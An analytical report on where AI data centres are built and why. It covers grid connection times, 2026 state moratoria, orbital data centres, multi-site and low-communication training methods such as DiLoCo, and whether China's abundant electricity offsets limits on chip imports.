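Within the United States, large data centres mostly cluster where connections and permits come quickly, as we would expect if time to power decides where companies build. Of the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Texas's grid operator lets new power plants connect before all transmission line upgrades are finished, and reduces their output when lines become overloaded. Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit this approach with connection times of two to three years, compared with five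 to seven elsewhere in the country.

The five sites with the most power for computing are all in the South or Midwest:

- Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 MW and uses the gas turbines in Mississippi.
- New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has 1,037 MW. Nearly 500 MW was running within 18 months, because construction and the air-quality review went ahead at the same time.
- Stargate Abilene has 824 MW. It began partly on gas turbines, and its developers planned to add grid power as it grew.
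- Meta's Prometheus in Ohio has 676 MW, and Meta has planned 400 MW of on-site generation in that state.
- Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta has 636 MW.

The ranking changes quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because Texas and its neighbours also have cheap gas and plenty of land. Colossus 1 is better evidence, since xAI put speed above price when it paid for temporary generators there instead of waiting for grid power, which later reached the same site.

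Differences between countries are harder to explain. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 14%. The European Union has less than 5%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Yet Carnegie's model ranks the UAE ahead of the United States, and a one-year American delay would put Finland, Canada and India ahead too. Differences of a few per cent in site value can't explain such a large concentration.

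The model uses the same revenue for every country, so it leaves out an obvious reason for building in America. The largest cloud companies and AI developers are American, and they already have staff, suppliers and customers there. The model also covers only ten countries. Malaysia isn't one of them, although Epoch AI's database lists two large sites there. That database covers mainly American projects, so its site counts are a poor guide to national shares.

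Europe's position fits the emphasis on speed better. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories", a plan for up to five sites with around 100,000 AI chips each. Stargate Abilene received its first chips that month and was running about 100,000 by December. By June 2026, construction of the gigafactories had not begun. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

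### When governments pause construction

Texas attracted builders partly because it had few regulatory obstacles, but this changed in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid and stopped new connections until the audit was complete. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explained that the order might not apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory, or to sites that relied entirely on their own power. On-site generation was a way around the pause for a few weeks.

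Abbott's next order mostly closed that route. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres, as National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported. The agency issues the air permits that gas turbines need. According to a report by two campaign groups, cited by Kern, the agency still mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days. Abbott's office denied that any permits had been approved.

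The permit freeze lasted about eight weeks. Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November, and the agency resumed normal reviews later that month. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) notes that ERCOT had collected the information it needed on community impacts but planned to publish its findings only on 10 December. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. A builder in Texas therefore has a brief chance to get a permit but little certainty about a grid connection.

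New York also acted through its governor, Kathy Hochul, who on 14 July 2026 stopped new large data centres for up to a year, according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). The pause applies to data centres above 50 MW, so it would stop the 100 MW site but not the 10 MW one. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, calls it the first statewide moratorium and counts 14 state legislatures that had considered restrictions. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported that a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul by early December.

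More pauses are likely in 2027. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to halt new large projects on her first day in office, and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are considering an 18-month moratorium. A pause on new projects would probably spare Project Jupiter, a campus in the state for Oracle and OpenAI. In Arizona, Democrats won control of the state government in November, and *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* (Boan, 2026) reports that party leaders plan to take up a moratorium in January. The article also quotes a Republican who expects the moratorium to make no difference.

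Cities and counties can act faster than states. In October 2026, Oakland passed a 45-day moratorium on data centres, and San Francisco passed a similar one. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* cites a campaign group's count of at least 26 moratoria, bans and similar measures passed or proposed in California since June.

In September, Thailand asked the developers of nearly 50 projects already under construction to stop work until it had written new rules. The cabinet agreed in November on rules that would confine sites above 20 MW to industrial zones, according to AFP's *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centres*. Officials had received requests for more than 30,000 MW and thought at most a quarter reflected genuine plans.

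A pause in one state probably moves more construction than it prevents, as long as other places still allow building. In Carnegie's model, moving to a second-choice site that takes three months longer costs the builder about $178 million, while waiting a year for the pause to end costs three times as much. Pauses would have a greater effect if many of the states that builders favour adopted them at once. Existing sites would also become more valuable, because their owners already have power and can install more efficient chips without a new connection.

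### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to avoid queues and local opposition by putting chips on satellites. A satellite in a suitable orbit receives sunlight almost all the time, at about 1,360 watts per square metre. Solar panels that convert a quarter of this into electricity would need an area of about 0.3 square kilometres to supply 100 MW.

Cooling requires large structures too. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A surface radiates εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where ε is its emissivity (here 0.9), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is its temperature in kelvins. At 45 °C, a radiator gives off about 520 watts per square metre from each side. Radiating 100 MW from both sides would take about 96,000 square metres, the area of 13 football pitches, and more if sunlight fell on the radiator. This is possible in principle, but all the equipment would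 have to be launched into space.

Carnegie's figures suggest what a builder could afford to pay for launches. Suppose orbit makes electricity free and saves a year of waiting, which together are worth a little under $1 billion. It also saves about $1.2 billion on the building and its electrical and cooling equipment, if the upfront cost is around $6 billion, as the paper's estimate for land implies. If the satellites weigh 20 kg for each kilowatt of power, an illustrative figure, the whole system weighs 2,000 tonnes. The savings come to about $1,100 per kilogram, which has to cover solar panels and radiators as well as the launch. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket costs about $4,000 per kilogram at list price. Launches would have to become several times cheaper before orbit made financial sense for this site.

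Replacing chips adds to the cost of an orbital data centre. Carnegie's model assumes new chips every four years in a building that keeps its power and cooling equipment. In orbit, unless robots can swap the chips, an operator would have to launch new solar panels and radiators with each generation of chips.

Orbital data centres are still at the stage of small tests. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, and Google has announced two test satellites for early 2027. All 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database are on the ground. Even a 10 MW orbital site would be far larger than these tests, so a builder who needs power within two or three years can ignore the option.

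### What the choice of site does to jurisdiction

The fifth assumption behind compute governance was that compute stays under the jurisdiction where it is located. This is reasonably accurate for a finished data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily inspect, regulate and tax a company that has sunk money into its territory than one that serves the country from another continent.

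The government has less power before construction, when the company can still go elsewhere. A rule that adds a year to approvals costs the builder about $543 million and may well drive the project away. A rule that adds expense but no delay is easier for the builder to accept. If the operator of the 100 MW site had to spend $5 million a year on inspections, the total over the site's life would be about $60 million, roughly a third of the cost of a three-month delay. A government could therefore offer fast approval in return for regular access by inspectors, and the builder would gain if this saved even a few months.

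About 80% of a data centre's upfront cost goes to equipment that can be moved by lorry and that operators replace every few years. The owner of an older site can install the next generation of chips in another country if power is available there and export rules allow it. An official who counts chips should therefore check periodically that they are still in the building.

A site's power supply can also fall under a different authority from its buildings. Tennessee regulates the buildings of Colossus 2, while Mississippi regulates the turbines that supply it. An official in Memphis who looked only for power plants on the property would miss the site's main source of electricity. Anthropic and the software company Cursor also share the site's chips with their owner, SpaceX's AI division.

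Hosting a foreign company's data centre gives a country only limited control over the models running there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the example of a Microsoft-built data centre in Kenya, which would still depend on foreign chips and regular model updates from abroad. The host could shut the data centre down or set conditions for its use, but the developer's home government could regulate the company and might stop it from sending new models to the site.

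## Deciding whether to spread a workload over several sites

A company that can't get 100 MW in one place may be able to get 50 MW in each of two places, or 10 MW in each of ten. Dividing the chips makes little difference if they are used to answer users' questions. But training a model across several sites requires the chips to exchange a great deal of data, and a slow connection between the sites can waste most of the power.

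### Why training favours one site

At every step of a training run, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, a list of how much each of the model's parameters should change.

Operators divide a training workload in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among chips, which must exchange results many times per step, so they usually sit in the same rack. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of the model to different groups of chips. Data parallelism gives each group its own copy of the model and a share of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients once per step. Data parallelism is the simplest of these methods to spread over several sites.

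Every copy of the model needs the combined gradient before it can continue, so the slowest chip or link determines the speed of the whole run. Microsoft designed its Fairwater site in Atlanta to keep delays short. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), GPUs there exchange data at 800 gigabits a second, and the building has two storeys to shorten the cables.

### A worked example with two sites

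Suppose a developer splits the 100 MW site into two 50 MW sites, 1,000 km apart, and trains a model with 400 billion parameters. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to calculate the gradient. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, a step requires 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. At the central estimate of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second for 100 MW, each step takes 2.4 seconds.

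Each site then sends its gradient to the other:

communication time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per km

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 6.4 × 10¹² bits. The distance adds only 5 milliseconds, so bandwidth matters far more. The table shows what happens to the 18-day run of 10²⁶ operations if the chips wait during every exchange. The last column assumes that the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps and compress them to 4 bits per parameter, and it leaves out any loss in model quality.

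| Link between the sites | Time for one 16-bit exchange | Length of run, exchanging every step | Length of run, exchanging every 500 steps at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits a second (home upload) | 30 hours | 2,200 years | 14 months |
| 10 gigabits a second (business internet) | 11 minutes | 13 years | 20 days |
| 1 terabit a second | 6.4 seconds | 67 days | 18 days |
| 51 terabits a second (one pair of fibres) | 0.13 seconds | 19 days | 18 days |

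An ordinary internet connection is too slow for conventional training across several sites, but a single pair of optical fibres with the best standard equipment slows training by only about 5%. Epoch AI puts the cost of laying fibre underground at $53,000 per kilometre, so a 1,000 km connection would cost around $53 million. That is about 2% of the $2.4 billion that Epoch's figures imply for the buildings and racks of a 100 MW site.

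A larger model doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Doubling the number of parameters doubles both the data to send and the computation in each step, so the share of time lost stays the same. Faster chips do make it worse, because they finish each step sooner. So do mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that uses one parameter in 18 needs 18 times the bandwidth of an ordinary model with the same computation per step, because the sites must still exchange updates for all its parameters.

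Larger batches reduce the number of exchanges, but only up to the critical batch size. Beyond that, more text per step hardly improves the update.

### Linking campuses with dedicated fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applies the same reasoning to a training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's. The run would use 10 GW, which no single American site could easily supply. The hypothetical design places a data centre beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects the data centres with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

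This example assumes a 100-day training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them used for each token. Extrapolating from published results gives an estimated critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, at which each step takes about 4.8 seconds. Exchanging gradients between sites should take no more than 5% of that time, or 240 milliseconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, and sending the gradients at 6 petabits a second takes about another 190, so the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds in total.

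Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but carrying it takes only about 120 pairs of fibres. The researchers estimate that the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the racks. They conclude that such a run is technically feasible and would take at most five days longer than a run at a single site.

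The weakest part of the design is probably the batch size, which is 17 times DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's batches of 63 million tokens, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and the same network would make the run about 80% longer. More fibre would reduce the delay, but even with unlimited bandwidth, the 24 milliseconds of travel time would remain, equal to 9% of each step. The researchers also acknowledge that these particular power plants are unlikely to be available.

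Microsoft is building something similar on a smaller scale. It has connected the Atlanta campus to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin with dedicated fibre that will eventually reach other sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports 120,000 miles of this fibre and cites the availability of land and power as the reason for spreading the work. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, said in the announcement that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached this scale. Microsoft did not name a model trained across both campuses or disclose the bandwidth between them, so the announcement is much better evidence of its plans than of its results.

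### Training with rare exchanges

Fibre solves the problem by making exchanges fast. The other approach is to make them rare. Arthur Douillard and his colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Each site starts with the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains alone for a fixed number of steps, for example 100 or 500.
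3. It calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start, and the sites average these changes.
4. The sites treat the average as if it were a gradient and use it to update the shared model. The update also carries over some of the momentum of earlier ones, which works much better than simply averaging the models.

Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the total data sent by a factor of 500. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes poorer combined updates as a result of exchanging less often. The changes made at different sites tend to be nearly at right angles to one another, so if eight sites each move a distance R, their average moves only about R/√8, or about a third as far.

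The loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Extending that trend to 10,000 copies, far beyond anything tested, suggests that a developer would need six times as much computation for the same result.

Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model into fragments that the sites exchange one at a time while training continues, so the chips rarely wait. With 4-bit compression, this needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional data parallelism, but all the sites must still stay synchronized.

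Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can catch up later. The program averages the length and direction of the changes separately, so adding sites no longer shrinks the update. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, this system kept 88% of its capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop failed chips.

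The researchers calculated that training a five-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with the chips computing 95% of the time, needs 198 gigabits a second of bandwidth with conventional training and 0.84 with their method. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this run used 2 to 5 gigabits a second and was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper itself calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged for more bandwidth.

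The quality results are encouraging but mixed. With nine billion parameters, the decoupled model scored 0.2 points higher than the conventional one on text and 0.9 points lower on images. With five billion, it scored 0.3 points higher on text and 2.1 points lower on images. The researchers acknowledge that a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues found that a version of DiLoCo performed worse than conventional training. Compression also has a limit. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

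The main doubt is about scale. The largest of these comparisons for which the paper gives both model size and amount of training data, five billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations is more than 3,000 times larger. Douillard and colleagues find that their method improves relative to conventional training as models and datasets grow, which is a reason for optimism, but the method remains unproven for frontier models.

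Work on the method continues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement among the sites with approximate agreement, to suit slow, unreliable connections. In July 2026, Miller's *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* still described Google's work as research.

### Is single-site training still the norm?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that single-site training would remain the norm for two years. It reasoned that the largest run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of that period, and that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would have twice as many.

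The forecast has about a year left, and its reasoning has held up so far. If the same trend of fivefold annual growth continues, the largest run at the end of 2026 would need about a million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million and Stargate Abilene has just over a million. Some of these chips serve other customers or purposes, so the actual margin is smaller, but a leading developer can still fit a record run on one campus.

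Whether developers actually do so is harder to establish, because they seldom disclose where they train. Some had already divided runs before Epoch AI made its forecast:

- Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that neither their number nor their distance apart is clear. Epoch AI believes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together.
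- *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one company trained across many sites.
- Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart in May 2025.

Single-site training was therefore never universal. But Google's examples, at least, may involve neighbouring buildings or campuses within one region, which an official could reasonably treat as one large site. A frontier run spread over half a continent would be a much bigger change, and there is little public evidence of one.

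### Work that divides easily

Inference is easy to spread over several sites because each copy of a model can process requests independently. Each site needs to receive the model only once, which takes 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection for the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. After that, the traffic is mostly text. Ten 10 MW sites can serve about as many users as one 100 MW site, as long as each site has enough chips to hold the model.

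Reinforcement learning can be partly split across sites. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Any site with a copy of the model can generate attempts and send them back as text. For a model with 32 billion parameters, generating an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations and produces about 40 kilobytes of text. That is more than 100 times as much computation per bit sent as in the two-site training run.

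The sites generating attempts need updated copies of the model, but the copies can be slightly out of date. Developers often let them run two to five updates behind, so that new copies can arrive while work continues. Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with help from more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that generating attempts took four times as much computation as training on them. If a 100 MW job divided the same way, 80 MW could be spread over several sites and only 20 MW would need fast connections.

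That ratio comes from one fairly small project, which discarded many attempts because the model could learn nothing from them. Prime Intellect also trained the project's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single site. Still, if reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, the part of a run that needs a single site will shrink.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but restrict the connections out of each group. The groups would have enough bandwidth to send the text that inference produces, but too little to exchange the gradients that training requires. This would do less to stop reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks are also sent as text, although updated models would reach the groups slowly.

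### Pooling phones, laptops and home GPUs

The extreme case is to spread the workload over devices that people already own. These are already paid for and connected to the grid, so nobody has to wait for a new substation.

Heat limits how much power the smallest devices can use. In still air, a surface loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room. If a case is still comfortable to hold when it is 15 °C warmer than the room, a phone can get rid of about 3 W and a large tablet about 13 W. Laptops have fans, so they can run at tens of watts. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card can run at several hundred watts for as long as its owner tolerates the noise and the electricity bill.

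The table compares a GPU in Microsoft's Atlanta data centre with two home devices. The tablet's efficiency is a generous estimate, because it is based on the tablet sustaining its peak speed at 13 W.

| | 2024 iPad Pro | Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | Nvidia GB200 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained power | about 13 W | 450 W | 1,200 W |
| Peak operations per second | 3.8 × 10¹³ (AI circuits) | 1.65 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) |
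| Operations per joule | up to 2.9 × 10¹² | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹² or 2.1 × 10¹² |
| Memory | 8 or 16 GB | 24 GB | about 190 GB, shared with 71 other GPUs |
| Connection to other machines | 60 megabits a second | 60 megabits a second | 800 gigabits a second |
| Availability | when idle and charging | when idle | nearly all the time |

Energy alone doesn't rule out home devices, because the tablet's specialised circuits could come close to the GB200's efficiency. The gaming card, however, uses nearly six times as much energy as the GB200 for each 16-bit operation. Matching the peak speed of the GPUs at the 100 MW site would take about half a million gaming cards drawing over 200 MW, or 4.2 million tablets, all running continuously.

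Memory is a more serious obstacle. With DiLoCo, each participant needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, plus about twice that amount to keep track of past updates. At 16 bits per value, the gaming card could train a model of at most four billion parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model would need 2.4 terabytes, or the full memory of 100 such cards.

Each participant can hold a few of a model's layers instead of the whole model, but participants then have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout each training step. This communication is less of a bottleneck for larger models, because computation grows with the square of a layer's width while the data to send grows only in proportion to the width. The company Pluralis Research reduced the data by a factor of up to 100 and trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. It trained another, with 7.5 billion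 parameters, over a network of volunteers.

Bandwidth is the worst constraint on training across home computers. At 60 megabits a second, a home computer needs more than seven hours to upload a 4-bit update for 400 billion parameters. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek V3 using conventional data parallelism over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

Recruiting enough people is also hard. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a record 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second during the Covid-19 pandemic. Gensyn's *GPT@home* puts the number of devices at two million. By the central estimate, a single 10 MW site performs 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, more than twice as many. Today's home GPUs are faster, particularly with the compact number formats that AI uses, so a similar effort might now match or exceed the 10 MW site, but it would still fall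 well short of the 100 MW site.

Today's projects that train models over the internet are smaller again, even though they don't rely only on home computers. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, took 6 × 10²² operations to train. Its participants alternated between about 38 minutes of training and seven minutes of exchanging updates, so training was paused for roughly a sixth of the run. The largest active network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model. It delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a seventh as many as the 10 MW site.

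These projects have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can keep recruiting computers so quickly. Its optimistic guide is Bitcoin, whose network has equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt data centre. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI network would need to offer a comparable reward.

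Home devices are therefore best suited to running small models for their owners. Gaming cards can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning with models that fit in their memory, fine-tune small models, and help train models with perhaps tens of billions of parameters. Phones can do little more than run small models, and none of these devices is a realistic way to train a frontier model.

### Do large runs need large sites?

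Power shortages lead developers to split training across sites only at very large scales. A developer who needs 100 MW can find it at one site, and has little reason to accept the extra engineering, permits and points of failure that come with several. Epoch AI expects companies to keep building single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link sites of hundreds of megawatts or more once they want over 10 GW. Long waits for grid connections may lead them to link sites sooner. Even then, every part of the run would be at a large site. An official who monitored only sites above 100 MW would see all of them, but would have to find out that they were being used for the same run.

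A developer who wanted to hide a run would choose differently, and might train the 400-billion-parameter model at ten 10 MW sites with 3,200 GPUs each. If the sites exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps while training continued, each would need a connection of only about 12 gigabits a second. With the efficiency loss that Epoch AI reports for eight copies of a model, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 27 days instead of 18. If Google's more recent results held at this scale, the delay would be much smaller.

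This plan depends on methods that researchers have tested publicly only on much smaller runs, and the developer would still have to acquire 32,000 advanced chips without attracting attention. But its power and communication needs do not make it impossible. Scher and Thiergart expected large runs to stay at a few big sites unless governments restricted them, and to spread out in secret if an international agreement banned them. They therefore recommended tracking chips more than buildings, and warned that inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. With GB300s, such a site would draw about 16 MW.

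The assumption that large runs need large sites fairly describes what companies prefer while large sites are legal and available. It is least reliable when a rule gives someone a reason to avoid those sites. If a run pools computers from many owners, there is also no single company in control of it, so an official who discovers the run may have nobody to order to stop.

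## Judging whether abundant power offsets limits on chips

A country that can't buy the best accelerators might try to compensate by running a larger number of less efficient chips and using more electricity. If that worked, export controls on chips would be much less effective against any country with a strong grid, and China has the largest grid in the world.

### Who thinks power decides, and who thinks chips do

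Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because energy subsidies made power there practically free. He had a commercial interest in this argument, since export controls kept Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, also credit China with an electricity advantage over the United States, because its grid is larger, has unused capacity and grows faster, but they don't claim that this makes up for missing chips. They want American and allied companies to build data centres abroad, partly to compensate for slow construction at home.

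On the other side, the Council on Foreign Relations has argued that China's chip output is too small for the controls to fail. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks China is short of chips and the United States is short of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, seems to agree. Egan (2025) quotes him in *Global Compute and National Security* as saying that money had "never been the problem" and that the bans on advanced chips were.

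### What the electricity costs

Running the 100 MW site at full power for 90 days uses 216 GWh, which costs about $13 million at an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Under the central assumptions used earlier, the site performs about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, roughly as many as Grok 4's training took.

The chips cost far more than the electricity. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run implies about $1.5 billion for the racks of a 100 MW site, while Carnegie's model implies nearly $5 billion. Spread over four years, that is $90 million to $300 million every 90 days, or 7 to 23 times the electricity bill.

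If the same number of chips ran at the same speed but needed twice the energy per operation, the result would depend on whether the owner could get more power.

| Over 90 days | Original chips | Twice the energy, 200 MW available | Twice the energy, only 100 MW available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running at full speed | all | all | half |
| Operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Electricity bill | $13 million | $26 million | $13 million |

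With more power available, the owner pays another $13 million for electricity. The site also needs twice the electrical and cooling equipment, which costs about $1 billion per 100 MW. Spread over 15 years, that adds another $15–20 million. The extra electricity and equipment together raise the total cost of the computation by roughly 10–25%.

If power is capped, the owner loses half the computation, which would bring in about $285 million over 90 days at the rental prices in Carnegie's model. Inefficient chips are therefore far more damaging to an owner whose power is capped than to one with spare power, who faces only a modest expense.

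A short formula covers both cases:

computation per second = utilisation × the smaller of (chips × peak speed) and (power ÷ energy per operation)

If the first quantity is smaller, chips are the limit, and more efficient chips of the same speed would save money but add no computation. If the second is smaller, power is the limit, and extra chips add no computation unless the owner runs all the chips at lower power.

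### How far energy can replace a chip

Under the formula, electricity alone appears to be a poor substitute for chips. An owner with a fixed number of chips can run each one at higher power, but under the cube law, doubling a chip's power raises its speed by at most 26%, and cooling may limit the gain further.

Cheap power helps more with old chips than with new ones. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed and uses about 1.8 times as much energy per operation. An owner short of power would probably replace it, but one with power to spare can keep it running for about $400 of electricity a year. A country with abundant electricity can therefore keep its old chips running as it adds new ones.

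Power can also make up for less advanced manufacturing. Chinese manufacturers can't match TSMC's newest processes, so their chips need more energy for the same work. A buyer who doesn't mind using the extra energy can still use them. But manufacturers still have to make those chips in large numbers, and each one needs memory.

### Huawei's systems against Nvidia's

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which went on sale in 2025, is an example of this trade. It links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators so they can work as one machine. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack.

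| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei's figure as a multiple of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 |
| Memory beside the accelerators | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| System power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power for the same peak speed | 0.81 kW per 10¹⁵ operations a second | 1.86 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's system is faster, but it needs more than five times as many chips and almost four times as much power. SemiAnalysis didn't think the extra power demand would hold China back.

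A 100 MW site could hold about 120 of these systems, with 46,000 accelerators. At 40% utilisation it would take 80 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, compared with about 35 days for a site full of GB200s. To finish in 35 days, a Chinese developer could build a 230 MW site. Electricity for the run would cost about $6.5 million more than for an American run on GB200s, which is little for a leading developer. But the site would also need about 107,000 accelerators instead of 33,500, more than half of what Huawei could make in 2025 by one American estimate. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, said in the middle of that year that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to CEPA.

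The software could widen the gap. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But Huawei's own engineers reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% utilisation. At that utilisation, the 80-day run would take 107 days. So the software makes training slower and adds engineering work, but it doesn't make large-scale training on Huawei's chips impossible.

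Huawei plans to rely even more on large numbers of chips in its later systems. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for late 2026, with 8,192 accelerators and a peak of 8 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. Huawei claimed this was 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin rack, which has 72 GPU packages. By that comparison, one Rubin package matches about 17 Huawei chips, whereas one GB200 GPU matched about three Huawei chips in 2025. Part of the increase comes from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, at which Rubin is unusually fast, but the gap is also much wider than before at 16 bits. The Atlas 960, planned for late 2027, would have 15,488 accelerators and almost four times the computing power of the Atlas 950.

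Linking thousands of chips into one machine makes each chip more useful, but it doesn't increase the number of chips China can make.

### China's electricity and its chip output

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. According to official Chinese figures, China had about 3,350 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2024, having added more than 400 GW that year. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which on average run well below their rated capacity.

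Huawei aims to produce 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to CEPA. At the CloudMatrix's 1.46 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.3, running all of them would take about 1.1 GW, or 10 TWh a year. China generated roughly 10,000 TWh in 2024, so a full year's production of chips would need about 0.1% of its electricity. Ten times as many chips would need about 1%. Local shortages of substations or cooling may delay particular sites, but electricity doesn't limit Chinese AI computing as a whole.

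At 16-bit precision, those 600,000 chips have a combined peak speed equal to that of about 470,000 H100s, less than half the capacity of Stargate Abilene. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1–2% as many in 2026. On these figures, China isn't catching up, though its output may still be growing.

Estimates of Chinese output differ widely. Kessler gave his ceiling while defending the controls, and Huawei had a stock of silicon that TSMC had made before realising it was going to Huawei. Production targets can also be too optimistic. But even if Huawei's output were double its target, a year's chips would have slightly less computing power than Abilene.

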